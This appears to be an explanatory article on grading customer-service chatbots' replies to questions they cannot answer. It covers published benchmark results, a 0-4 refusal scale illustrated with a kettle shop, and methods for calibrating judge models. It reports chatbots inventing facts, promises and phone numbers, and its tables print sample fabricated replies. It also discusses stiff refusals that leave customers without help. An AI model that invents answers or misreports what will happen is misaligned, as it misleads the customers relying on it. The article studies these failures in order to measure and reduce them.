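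Invented questions look artificial when they depend on too many missing facts. *RPCBench* generates questions using instructions that call for a realistic need and only one premise that the available information can't settle. "My steel kettle arrived on Monday and the lid sticks. Is that covered?" sounds more like a customer's message than "What is your policy on lid malfunctions?" does.

### What the benchmarks found

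Two benchmarks from 2025 showed that strong models often answer when they shouldn't. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of them, FailSafeQA, which has 220 cases based on long company filings. To make questions unanswerable, the researchers either removed the filing or replaced it with an unrelated one. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best overall score when they altered the wording of questions or simulated scanning errors in the filings, but it fabricated information in 41 per cent of the cases where it should have declined. A model from Writer, the company that made the test, scored best at declining. Almost every model did worse with no document than with the wrong one, so a test for customer-service chatbots should include searches that return nothing.

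*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, most of them unrelated to customer support. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two models decline to answer 24 per cent less often on average. Miao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for one Qwen model, whose reasoning version declined 18 percentage points more often than the standard version. Because these results conflict, a company can't assume that a reasoning model will guess less.

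The questions in the test by Miao and colleagues are closer to those a company chatbot gets, since they come from real business use in China. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, declining 42.7 per cent of the time, while the worst model declined 6.6 per cent of the time. Each question came with about eight other instructions, on things like format and tone, which may have made declining harder.

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on *HopRefusalBench*, a set of 889 multi-step reasoning questions, and gave them a Wikipedia search tool. A refusal counted only if the model gave the right reason. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, did this 42.9 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 25.2 per cent of the time. All ten did best on questions with false premises and worst on questions that lacked a necessary detail, where none exceeded 12 per cent. A customer-service test made mainly of false-premise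 questions would therefore overstate how well a chatbot handles unanswerable questions.

Other recent results are much better. The Gemini 3.5 model in *Orbit AI* declined all 20 unanswerable questions, with or without documents. Twenty questions are too few to rule out guessing, since a chatbot that guesses 13 per cent of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of declining all 20. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) asked each of 40 questions with its evidence present, missing, mixed with distractions or contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached a joint success score of 0.944.

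Differences in instructions may explain part of the spread. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol multiple-choice medical questions with no documents and no warning that some had no answer. The model got 94.6 per cent of the answerable questions right but recognised only 8.6 per cent of the unanswerable ones. In an earlier study of the same kind of question, warnings raised the share of unanswerable questions that GPT-4o recognised from 3.7 per cent to between 44 and 52 per cent. A company should therefore test its chatbot with the same system prompt it will use with customers.

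Benchmarks that simulate whole support conversations don't yet separately measure how well a chatbot handles questions it cannot answer. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), an agent handles 97 banking tasks using 698 documents, and some tasks test whether it turns down ineligible customers. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 25.5 per cent. The score depends on whether the bank's database ends up in the correct state, so it doesn't show how often the agent invented an answer.

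CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants, mixes ordinary tasks with requests that the assistant can't fulfil. A model gets credit for a task only if it succeeds in all three attempts. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 earned credit on 59.9 per cent of tasks, and on 94.5 per cent after it was given a bank of learned skills. The kettle shop should also ask each question several times, since a chatbot that declines twice may still invent a phone number on the third attempt.

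## Grading replies to questions the chatbot cannot answer

Pass-or-fail grading can identify replies that invent a phone number, but it doesn't distinguish good ways of declining from bad ones. If a customer asks the kettle shop for a phone number, "I don't know" passes the strict rule. A reply that explains what information the chatbot lacks and gives the shop's email address also passes, but is far more useful to the customer.

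### A scale from 0 to 4

A grader can record this difference on a five-grade scale. The one below is an illustration, not a published standard.

| Grade | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| 0 | States an invented answer as fact |
| 1 | Gives a hedged guess, or hides an invention inside a refusal |
| 2 | Truthfully says that the chatbot doesn't know and offers nothing more (a stiff admission) |
| 3 | Says what information is missing and gives a next step found in the supplied context |
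| 4 | Does everything in grade 3, answers any part of the question that the context covers, and sounds natural |

Replies at grades 3 and 4 are helpful refusals. Here is the scale applied to the shop's two unanswerable questions.

| Grade | "What number can I ring?" | "My kettle arrived cracked, what will you do?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "You can ring us on 01632 960017." | "We'll send you a free replacement." |
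| 1 | "I don't have a phone number, but a colleague will ring you today." | "I can't say for certain, but you should get a refund." |
| 2 | "I do not have that information." | "I do not have that information." |
| 3 | "No phone number is available to me. Email help@example.com." | "I have no information about damaged kettles. Email help@example.com." |
| 4 | "I'm afraid I don't have a phone number to give you. You can email help@example.com instead, and help is available there on weekdays." | "I'm sorry your kettle arrived cracked. You can return it within 30 days with your receipt, but I don't know whether we'd offer a refund, a repair or a replacement. To find out, please email help@example.com, where help is available on weekdays." |

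The phone number works and the shop does refund cracked kettles, but both replies still fail the strict rule.

**Grades 0 and 1** differ in whether the reply gives the customer any warning. Someone who reads "I can't say for certain" may check before throwing the kettle away. The warning is much weaker when a reply admits not knowing one thing and then makes an unsupported claim about another. A customer who believes the unhedged claim "A colleague will ring you today" may wait by the phone all afternoon. Both grades fail the strict rule, so a company could merge them without changing any verdict, but keeping them separate may help to find the cause of the failures. A chatbot with many 0s is probably ignoring its instruction to admit ignorance, while one with many 1s seems to follow the instruction and then add something to soften the refusal.

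The line **between 1 and 2** separates failing replies from passing ones. A grader can cross out the admission, the apology and the hedges, then check whether any claim remains. In "I can't say for certain, but you should get a refund", the claim about the refund remains, so the reply fails. No claim remains in "I don't know whether we'd offer a refund, a repair or a replacement". "I don't know whether you'll get a full refund" is harder to grade, because "full" suggests that the customer will get at least some money back. The grader should treat that as a presupposition and give the reply a 1.

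Some replies look like honest refusals but contain an unsupported denial. For example, "We don't have a phone line, so please email help@example.com" gets a 1, while "I don't have a phone number" counts as an honest admission.

**To score 3 rather than 2,** a reply has to name the missing information and give a next step. A reply that does only one stays at 2. "Please email help@example.com" is useful, but a customer who asked for a phone number may think the chatbot misunderstood and ask again. The next step also has to be specific enough to follow, so "Please contact the shop" doesn't count without the email address.

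**To earn a 4 rather than a 3,** a reply has to use whatever else in the context bears on the question. The reply about the cracked kettle has to mention the returns rule, and the reply about the phone number has to mention that help is available on weekdays. Adding the delivery time to either reply would be accurate but wouldn't raise the grade, because it helps with neither problem. If the context covers no part of the question, this requirement doesn't apply. Tone can only make the difference between a 3 and a 4.

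### Checking for inventions before judging tone

Many of the inventions in otherwise honest refusals read like attempts to help. "Call us on 01632 960017" seems considerate even if the customer never asked for a number, because someone with a broken kettle would probably like to speak to a person. "A colleague will ring you today" sounds more attentive than an email address, but it promises a service that the prompt doesn't mention. "You should get a refund" is comforting, but the customer can read "should" as a prediction or as a statement of their rights, and the prompt supports neither.

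A grader who judges tone first may prefer a reply like this one to "I do not have that information":

> Oh no, I'm so sorry about your kettle! I've let the team know, and a colleague will ring you today. You should get a refund, so please don't worry.

The reply gets a 0. The chatbot has no way to contact the team, and it has led the customer to expect a call and a refund without any basis.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) published human scores in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* that show how far helpfulness and honesty can diverge. They tested ways of getting Vicuna, a small model from 2023, to respond to questions with no definite answer. People scored the replies from 0 to 2 for honesty, helpfulness and comprehensibility (how well the reply showed understanding and analysis of the question). The table gives the average honesty and helpfulness scores for questions about the future, such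 as who will win an Oscar in 2051.

| Method | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 0.98 | 1.88 |
| Told to explain why if the question is unanswerable | 1.60 | 1.35 |
| Told to analyse first whether the question is answerable | 1.83 | 1.30 |
| Trained on examples of explained refusals | 1.65 | 1.95 |

The model scored higher for helpfulness with no instruction than with either instruction, but it was much less honest. Adding the helpfulness and honesty scores would hide most of the gap in honesty, because the uninstructed model would get 2.86 out of 4 and the most honest method would get 3.13.

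The trained version shows that a model can score well on both honesty and helpfulness. Deng and colleagues had the model rewrite answerable questions as unanswerable ones and write replies explaining what was wrong with the new questions. The model then compared each new pair with the original question and answer, and the researchers trained it on the pairs that differed enough. But the trained model still averaged only 1.38 for honesty and 1.24 for helpfulness across the four types of question they tested.

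A grader can keep a pleasant tone from hiding an invention by working in a fixed order:

1. Check every claim in the reply against the supplied context, ignoring tone. If any claim is unsupported, give a 0 or a 1 and stop.
2. Check whether the reply says what is missing and gives a next step from the context. If it doesn't do both, give a 2.
3. Check whether the reply answers the part of the question that the context covers and sounds natural. Give a 4 if it does both, and otherwise a 3.

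If a judge model does the grading, the company can put the first step in a separate prompt that doesn't mention tone or helpfulness. This should make the judge less likely to overlook an invented phone call just because the rest of the reply is kind.

### When the context supplies no next step

Suppose the owner of the kettle shop deletes the contact line from the prompt, so the chatbot has no email address to give. If grade 3 always required a next step, no reply could get more than a 2, and the grade would reflect the owner's mistake instead of the chatbot's behaviour.

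*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the communications company Dialpad that has a sensible rule for such cases. The judge must assess a chatbot only on what the chatbot could see in its instructions and tool results. If success depends on a fact that never appears there, the judge must not lower the chatbot's scores on following the procedure or using tools. The judge still records whether the customer's problem was solved, and notes the missing fact in its explanation.

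On the five-grade scale, a reply can also earn the top grade without a next step when the context doesn't contain one, provided it says that the chatbot has no alternative to suggest. "I'm afraid I don't have a phone number or any other contact details for the shop" would get a 4. "I do not have that information" would get a 2, because the customer can't tell whether it's worth asking for an email address instead.

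The grader should also record that the context had no next step. A 4 here means the chatbot did as well as it could, but the customer is no closer to getting help. If the owner finds 30 such replies in a week's records, they can fix all of them by restoring one line of the prompt. A company could instead cap these replies at 3 so that the problem lowers the average grade, but the owner couldn't tell from the average what to repair.

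A chatbot that hasn't been given contact details may offer general advice instead, and some of that advice contains factual claims. If it replies "You'll find our number on the contact page", it is claiming that the page exists and lists a number. "You could check whether your receipt has any contact details" is acceptable, because the prompt mentions receipts and the wording doesn't imply that the details are there. The grader can accept a suggestion like this without requiring one.

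### How published schemes grade refusals

Early research on refusals focused more on making replies sound relevant than on avoiding invented content. In *Saying No is An Art*, Shrivastava, Dhole and colleagues (2020) wanted to replace fixed replies such as "I'm not sure about that" because they thought these made customers think the system hadn't understood. In their example, someone asks a flight-booking chatbot whether they can talk to India's prime minister. The chatbot could ignore the question and offer to book a flight, or first say that it isn't sure. The researchers preferred a reply that names the subject, "I'm not sure how you can talk to Prime Minister Narendra Modi", before making the offer.

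One study compared two systems for writing refusals. The first rearranged the customer's question using nine grammatical templates, which worked for about 55 per cent of questions. The second was a language model trained on about 100,000 examples, which could respond to any question. Human raters judged 87.2 per cent of the model's replies grammatical, compared with 81.6 per cent for the templates, but rated the model's replies less relevant, at 3.66 out of 5 against 3.97. The ratings compare only these two systems, so they don't show whether people prefer either to a plain "I don't know".

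The model's lower relevance score points to a risk for customer service. When someone asked how to join MIT, the model replied that it wasn't sure what the eligibility criteria were, although the question hadn't mentioned any criteria. That addition is harmless, but a support chatbot can invent something in the same way. If a customer asks whether the shop's kettles have a guarantee, "I'm not sure how long your guarantee lasts" implies that they do. A refusal should repeat what the customer asked without adding to it.

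Deng and colleagues' scheme is closer to the five-grade scale. A reply gets 0 for honesty if it presents incorrect information as the answer, 1 if it acknowledges that something is unknown but still gives an incorrect answer, and 2 if it identifies the gap and everything it says is accurate. The scheme scores comprehensibility and helpfulness separately, which makes a stiff admission easy to recognise because it would get full marks for honesty and low marks for the other two.

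However, a strict grader would fail some of the sample replies in the guidelines. The example of complete honesty answers a question about the first animal to set foot on the Moon. It correctly says that none has, then adds that the first living beings to travel to the Moon were fruit flies and worms on Apollo 11 in 1969. This is false, since three astronauts had orbited the Moon on Apollo 8 the year before. The error is easy to miss because the reply has just corrected the question's false premise.

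The top example for helpfulness has a different fault. It answers a question about how technology will affect sport in 2040 with a long series of confident predictions about sensors, training programmes and virtual reality. These may be useful to a reader who wants ideas, but if annotators learn from the example that more detail means more help, they will also give high scores to a support chatbot that describes a refund process it has no information about.

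Schemes disagree most sharply about hedged guesses. Alansari and Luqman distinguish hallucinations from other errors in HalluScore, their test of general questions in Arabic. If a model expresses uncertainty while giving a wrong answer, they count it as an error but not a hallucination, because the model hasn't presented the information as fact. However, they do count a wrong answer as a hallucination if it is hedged with a phrase such as "many people believe". Their rules would produce the following verdicts at the kettle shop, which gives refunds and never replacements.

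| Reply about the cracked kettle | HalluScore's rules | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| "We'll replace it." | Hallucination | Fail |
| "I'm not sure, but we'd probably replace it." | Error, not a hallucination | Fail |
| "Many people believe that we replace cracked kettles." | Hallucination | Fail |
| "I'm not sure, but we'd probably refund you." | Neither | Fail |
| "I don't know what we'd offer you." | Not a hallucination | Pass |

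HalluScore's treatment of caution suits its purpose. The models it tests answer without supplied documents, so everything they write comes from training, and it is useful to measure whether their wrong answers express doubt. A model that hedges uncertain answers with words like "probably" is better than one that never hedges.

A grader for a company's own chatbot should fail hedged guesses, though it can record them separately from confident inventions. Customers have reason to think that a shop knows its own policies, so they may take "we'd probably replace it" as an informed estimate. It would be better for the chatbot to say that it doesn't know and give the shop's email address. If hedged guesses didn't count as hallucinations, a developer could also lower the measured hallucination rate by instructing the chatbot to add "probably" to its guesses, while customers kept receiving the same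 wrong information.

HalluScore's rule for partly inaccurate replies is also lenient. If the main answer is not a hallucination, annotators label the reply "no hallucination" and mark the inaccurate words. By that rule, they could give this label to "I don't have a phone number, but a colleague will ring you today" and mark the promised call. Marking the words is good practice, but the label would group the reply with honest refusals.

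Laskar and colleagues grade whole conversations instead of single replies. They used about 350,000 real support transcripts to write procedures for tasks such as rescheduling an appointment, then built 500 simulated conversations from them. A judge model assigns each conversation one of five outcomes. Three are success, partial success and failure. The other two are "appropriately transferred", if the chatbot was right to pass the customer to a person, and "appropriately out of scope", if the problem could not be solved and the chatbot said so.

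Both of these outcomes can pass, unlike in tests that count only completed tasks. To pass, the conversation must also score at least 4 out of 5 for following the procedure and for respecting the company's restrictions. The chatbot must not claim to have done something it didn't do, and a separate check of its tool use must find no serious failure. GPT-5.4 did best of the 17 models, passing 45.0 per cent of conversations on average across five judges. That figure covers every kind of outcome, so it doesn't show how well the model handled requests it couldn't fulfil.

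The outcome labels still leave some decisions to the judge. Suppose a customer asks the kettle shop for a phone number, and the chatbot has only an email address to give. A judge who thinks the customer wanted a number could call a bare "I don't know" appropriately out of scope. If the judge thinks the customer wanted to contact the shop, the same reply is a failure because it doesn't mention the email address. A company that uses these labels should decide in advance how broadly to interpret the customer's goal.

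The check for invented actions covers only completed actions, such as "I've cancelled your order". A promise such as "We'll send you a free replacement" would not trigger it, though the conversation could still lose points elsewhere, for example if the company's restrictions forbid inventing policies.

The judge's instructions also exempt announcements of a handoff, such as "I'm connecting you with a representative", unless the chatbot has a tool for transferring customers. In the simulation, a conversation ends when the chatbot transfers the customer, so the announcement can serve as the handoff itself. At the kettle shop, the same sentence would leave the customer waiting for someone who isn't coming, so it should get a 1. When a chatbot has a working handoff, using it is a next step found in the supplied context, and the reply can get a 3 or a 4. Any waiting time the reply mentions also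 needs support.

### How customers react

There is some evidence that customers respond better to an explanation or a referral than to a bare refusal. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, collected 2,148 written conversations from 179 Dutch-speaking participants, who played customers of airlines, online shops, travel agencies and telecoms firms. The participants believed they were talking to a chatbot, but student workers wrote the replies and labelled each one by type. The researchers then looked at the emotions that annotators found in the customer's next message.

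After an explanation, 34.5 per cent of the emotion labels were gratitude and 36.8 per cent were neutral. After a referral to help elsewhere, gratitude was more common than a neutral response. Customers reacted much worse to a group of replies that included misunderstandings, irony, inappropriate remarks and refusals to cooperate, such as "I can't help you with that". More than 55 per cent of the labels after those replies were anger, annoyance, confusion, disappointment or desire (which here suggests that the customer still wanted something).

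Gratitude made up only 23.5 per cent of the labels after an apology and 11.3 per cent after an expression of empathy. This is a reason not to raise a reply's grade just because it apologises. An apology can make a grade 4 reply sound more natural, but the reply still needs the email address.

These figures can't show that the type of reply caused the reaction. The students had instructions to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending, so they probably used refusals most when they were already trying to annoy the customer. Apologies may similarly have followed bad news. A customer who has received a referral may write "thank you" mainly because the conversation is over. The participants were also acting out scenarios and had no money at stake.

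Like satisfaction ratings, these emotions don't show whether a reply was true. They can help a company choose between two honest refusals, but a grader should fail a reply that invents something, even if the customer is grateful for it.

A refusal can also do more damage when it comes late in a bad conversation. In *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents*, Sandbank, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues (2017) studied two commercial support chatbots that predate today's language models. In their representative example, a customer asks for details of two flight quotes. The chatbot tells them to select "Buy", then gives instructions for renting a car. When the customer complains, it replies that it isn't trained on that yet and suggests rephrasing the question. The customer asks for a real person and is told that no live agents are available.

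Both replies pass the strict rule if the chatbot's last two statements were true, but the customer has explained the problem twice and has no other options. The researchers built a program to detect conversations like this one. Its signs included "not trained" replies that followed a customer's long message, an angry message or a request for a human. Using these and other behavioural signs improved the program's F1 score by around 20 per cent compared with using the text alone. The researchers also note that customers sometimes accept that a chatbot can't handle every request, so a single refusal doesn't necessarily indicate a problem.

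A grader can apply this to the five-grade scale by looking at consecutive replies. If the kettle shop's chatbot stiffly admits twice in a row that it can't answer, each reply still gets a 2, since neither contains made-up information. The grader should also flag the conversation, because the customer has now asked twice without being told about the email address.

### New York City's proposal

New York City may soon make some of these dead ends illegal. On 20 October 2026, its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service, which the consultant Brinsa (2026) describes in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*. The rules would cover phone menus as well as AI chatbots and require businesses to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine.

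The main target is what the city calls "doom loops". A business would be committing a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice if it promised customer service but repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to irrelevant menus or gave them unresponsive or erroneous answers. A chatbot could therefore cause trouble for its owner by inventing answers or by repeatedly refusing without helping. A single stiff admission that it cannot answer seems unlikely to meet that description.

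Under the proposal, the city would presume that a business is breaking the rules if it offers no way to reach a person, and the business would have to show otherwise. The proposal does not give every customer a right to speak to a person immediately. The system should let customers join a queue for a person in a single step, such as saying "agent", and give them an estimated wait. When nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can instead offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address, a contact form and a message service with a stated reply time.

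Brinsa quotes a public comment from someone who had struggled with a pharmacy's automated phone system and would have been satisfied with voicemail. The kettle shop's email address could serve a similar purpose when nobody is available to chat, but only if the chatbot mentions it. A grade 3 reply includes the address, but after a stiff admission the customer has to find it some other way.

The chatbot could also make up the estimated wait. A business that wants its chatbot to give waiting times has to connect it to the queue system, and the grader should compare each estimate with what that system returned.

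Brinsa also criticises companies that judge a chatbot by how many conversations never reach an employee, which the industry calls containment. This measure counts a conversation as a success even if the customer gives up after three refusals or leaves happy with an invented answer. Grading the replies exposes both failures.

### Whether a stiff admission should pass

The argument for giving a full pass to a stiff reply such as "I do not have that information" is that it fully meets the strict rule. The customer learns that the chatbot doesn't know and gets no false information to act on. If a test for fabrication counted such replies as partial failures, a company would find it harder to tell how often its chatbot invents things.

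A full pass also avoids pressuring developers to make refusals sound more helpful. A developer who sees low marks for stiff replies may instruct the chatbot to be warmer and always offer a solution. At the kettle shop, that could turn "I do not have that information" into "a colleague will ring you today", which is worse for the customer. Laskar and colleagues' scheme offers some support for this view, because a conversation can pass even with a low score for how concise and natural the chatbot sounds.

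On the other hand, the customer with the cracked kettle came for help and didn't get any. The chatbot was allowed to give the shop's email address, which was in the prompt, but didn't. A company that gives this reply full marks has no reason to improve it, and customers may give up or keep rephrasing the same question. Laskar and colleagues' scheme can also support failing the reply. If the company's procedure tells the chatbot to offer a handoff when it can't help, a bare refusal breaks that procedure.

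Most of the disagreement goes away if the grader records fabrication and refusal quality separately. A stiff admission that the chatbot cannot answer passes the fabrication check and gets 2 out of 4 for refusal quality. The kettle shop can then require every reply to pass the fabrication check before launch, and use the 2s to find refusals that should include an email address. High marks for other refusals should not offset an invented answer.

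Half marks are fair only when the chatbot could have offered more. Suppose a customer asks whether the shop sells blue kettles, and the prompt contains neither product information nor contact details. The reply "I don't know whether we sell blue kettles, and I don't have any contact details to give you" is a little abrupt, but it should get at least a 3 because it tells the customer everything the chatbot can truthfully say.

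## Checking whether the graders can be trusted

Suppose two people at the kettle shop grade the reply "You should get a refund". One fails it as an unsupported promise, and the other passes it as polite reassurance. Until they agree on how to apply the rule, nobody can tell whether a judge model applies it correctly. Calibration means comparing a judge's verdicts with those of people who know the rule, then correcting the judge, the rule or the labels where the verdicts differ.

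### How to calibrate a judge model

1. Write the rule down, with borderline examples.
2. Have several people label the same sample of replies without consulting each other.
3. Measure how well they agree, and clarify the rule if they agree poorly.
4. Adjust the judge's prompt using one part of the sample.
5. Test the finished prompt on a part that played no role in the adjustments.
6. Read the replies on which the judge and the people disagree.

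*MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test for models that answer questions about sound recordings, has a useful format for the first step. Each question has a rule in the form "Hallucinated if... Grounded if...", which the researchers refined by comparing it with human judgements. The judge's prompt also contains three examples of each verdict. For the cracked kettle, the shop's rule could be "Fabricated if the reply states or implies that the shop will offer a refund, repair or replacement. Not fabricated if it gives the returns rule or says that the chatbot doesn't know what the shop will offer."

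*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps at Nubank, a bank whose support chatbot answers questions such as "Where is my card?" Three analysts labelled each example and wrote down their reasons, and the majority decided the label. A company should also keep the individual votes, because many two-to-one splits suggest that the rule is unclear. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that some replies have more than one reasonable rating, and that people and models may choose differently when forced to pick one. A company could therefore let labellers mark a reply as open to either verdict.

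People agree less well on fine scales. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark about ambiguous shop policies, had people score replies from 1 to 5, and on most measures they agreed no better than chance. The researchers settled the labels through discussion with an adjudicator. Their judge came within one point of the human score 84 per cent of the time, but a judge that always gave a 3 would come within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. On the 0 to 4 scale for refusals, a one-point error can turn a failing 1 into a passing 2, so the kettle shop should also check agreement on pass or fail separately.

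Gupta and colleagues used 40 per cent of their examples to train the judge's prompt, 30 per cent to choose between versions and 30 per cent for the final test. A program rewrote the prompt using the analysts' reasons. On a check of how the chatbot verified customers' input, the short handwritten prompt was right 68.9 per cent of the time, worse than always giving the more common label (77.8 per cent). The rewritten prompt was right 88.9 per cent of the time. But this check had only 90 examples, so the final test contained about 27, and the rewritten prompt got only three more right than always giving the more common label would have.

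### Precision, recall and kappa

Suppose people and a judge model both grade 100 of the kettle shop's replies, with the results below. The counts come from a worked example in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026).

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flag | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| People pass | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

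**Precision** is the share of the judge's flags that people agree with, which is 40 of 60, or 0.67. **Recall** is the share of people's flags that the judge also raises, which is 40 of 50, or 0.80.

The judge and the people give the same verdict on 70 replies, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. People flag half the replies and the judge flags 60 per cent, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would flag 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of replies and both would pass 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent. **Cohen's kappa** removes this expected agreement:

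κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Kappa matters most when fabrication is rare. If 10 replies in 100 contain a fabrication, a judge that passes every reply agrees with people 90 per cent of the time but has a kappa of 0. Precision and recall are still necessary, because swapping the 10 and the 20 in the table would turn a judge that raises many false alarms into one that misses many fabrications, without changing kappa.

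Papers often report only an agreement percentage for their judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a test of general chat replies, and found that 85 per cent agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* reports that ByteDance's judge for OlaBench matched human labels on 82.6 per cent of examples for hallucination and 91.7 per cent for business risks such as overcommitting. These percentages are precise because they come from 5,000 labelled examples, but the hallucination figure is less impressive than it looks. If GPT-5.2 really hallucinated in 16.5 per cent of its replies on the benchmark, a judge that passed all of them would be right 83.5 per cent of the time. The labelled examples may have contained a different share of hallucinations, so this doesn't show that ByteDance's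 judge was useless.

The way ByteDance trained the judge could also hide some of its mistakes. People checked the replies that the judge flagged, but other language models checked the ones it passed, and the researchers discarded an example if the models disagreed. An invention that all the models missed would enter the training data as a good reply. The kettle shop should have people read some of the replies its judge passed, since only those can contain missed inventions.

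Judge models can agree with each other and still be wrong, but low agreement is a warning sign. With Nubank's handwritten prompt for one check, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had a kappa of 0 because the smaller model gave every example the same label. With the rewritten prompt, kappa rose to 0.745, but the smaller model still disagreed with the analysts on 18 per cent of examples.

A single kappa can also hide a criterion that the judge grades poorly. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a judge with a kappa of 0.9 on a common, easy criterion and 0.2 on a rare, difficult one. Pooling all the decisions gives about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. At the kettle shop, the easy criterion might be catching invented phone numbers and the difficult one catching implied refunds. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges differed most from people on safety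 measures, and that neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-5 was the better judge on every measure. The shop should therefore test its fabrication check and its refusal grades separately.

### What T-Tech found in 291 disagreements

Stoianov and colleagues adjusted their GPT-5.5 judge over several rounds using 660 past answers. From its disagreements with human labels, they found business rules missing from its instructions and cases where it had treated the conversation as evidence. They then stopped changing the judge and tested it on 1,025 other answers. At least three members of the support quality team had reviewed each one, and an answer counted as faulty if any of them had flagged an error.

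The judge's precision was 0.83, its recall was 0.74 and its kappa was 0.378. Together with the number of disagreements, these figures imply the following counts.

| | Judge flagged | Judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer flagged | 523 | 184 |
| No reviewer flagged | 107 | 211 |

A kappa of 0.378 looks poor, but the researchers read all 291 answers on which the judge and the reviewers disagreed and found several causes.

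| Cause of the disagreement | Flagged by | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition that was harmless by the reviewers' criteria | Judge | 67 |
| Missing information that the rules required | Judge | 40 |
| Currency symbol corrupted by the reviewers' software | Reviewers | 70 |
| Real error that the judge missed | Reviewers | 103 |
| Other | Reviewers | 11 |

The reviewers and the judge were both right about the 67 harmless additions, because they were checking different things. The reviewers assessed whether the customer had received good advice, and they could consult live records that the chatbot couldn't see. The judge checked whether the chatbot's own evidence supported the answer, so it correctly flagged all 67 under the strict rule.

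The corrupted symbols were a fault in the test. The chatbot's original answers were correct, but the software displayed them wrongly, so the reviewers flagged an error that no customer would have seen. The 40 omissions were real faults that the reviewers had missed, but they fall outside the strict rule because leaving something out is not fabrication.

When the researchers corrected the labels for the symbols and the omissions, kappa rose from 0.378 to 0.619, even though the judge's verdicts stayed the same. By the same counts, precision would rise to 0.89 and recall to 0.83. The judge would still miss about one faulty answer in six, and the 103 real errors account for nearly all of those misses.

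The corrected kappa is probably somewhat too high. The researchers changed labels only where the judge and the reviewers had disagreed, and every change moved a label towards the judge's verdict. They didn't read the 211 answers that both had passed, which might contain errors that both missed.

They read 124 of the answers that both sides had flagged, choosing those where the judge had reported only broken response rules. The reviewers had identified the same problem in only 32 of them. In 69, the judge had found a real violation, while the reviewers had flagged a corrupted currency symbol. These 69 count as agreement before and after the correction, although the two sides flagged different problems. Labellers should therefore write down which words they object to, so that the company can compare their reasons as well as their verdicts.

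Labellers testing a judge that applies the strict rule need the same rule and supplied context as the judge. T-Tech's labels are better suited to finding out whether customers received correct advice. The kettle shop's owner knows that the shop refunds cracked kettles, so they would probably pass "You'll get a refund" without thinking. Someone who has read only the prompt would make a better labeller.

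### The same answers under four judges

T-Tech also tested whether its results depended on the choice of judge. Stoianov and colleagues had four judge models grade the answers from two versions of their chatbot, using the same prompt and evidence. One version had learned to imitate example answers, while the final version had learned from rewards for supported claims. The table gives the share of each version's text answers that each judge flagged for unsupported or distorted claims or for breaking a response rule.

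| Judge | Imitation version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.5% | 1.5% |

All four judges ranked the final version higher, each by a statistically significant margin. The ranking also held when GPT-5.5 judged answers to 500 later conversations, with rates of 11.2 and 7.1 per cent. In a separate review of live conversations, human assessors found unsupported claims in 5.0 per cent of the imitation version's answers and 0.6 per cent of the final version's.

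The size of the improvement is much less certain. The final version cut the hallucination rate by about a third with GPT-5.5 as the judge, and by two-thirds with Kimi K3. Comparing rates from different judges can reverse the ranking. If one report gave the final version's rate under GPT-5.5, 8.6 per cent, and another gave the imitation version's rate under Kimi K3, 4.5 per cent, a reader would wrongly conclude that the imitation version hallucinated less.

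Readers can compare two chatbots within a report if the same judge graded both with the same prompt, questions and rules about supplied context. A second judge and a human check make the ranking more reliable. A very small gap is still weak evidence that one chatbot is better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a modest bias in the judge can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied.

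Rates from different reports are not comparable if any of those conditions differ, so readers cannot rank the LinkedIn, T-Tech and ByteDance chatbots by their published rates. A company that changes its judge also cannot compare its old and new rates unless it regrades the old answers with the new judge.

A company can try to correct its rate for the judge's known errors, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. If *f* is the share of replies the judge flags, *s* its recall and *a* the share of good replies it wrongly flags, then:

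true rate = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Suppose the kettle shop's judge flags 12 per cent of replies. On a sample labelled by people, it caught 80 per cent of fabrications and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of good replies. The corrected fabrication rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9 per cent.

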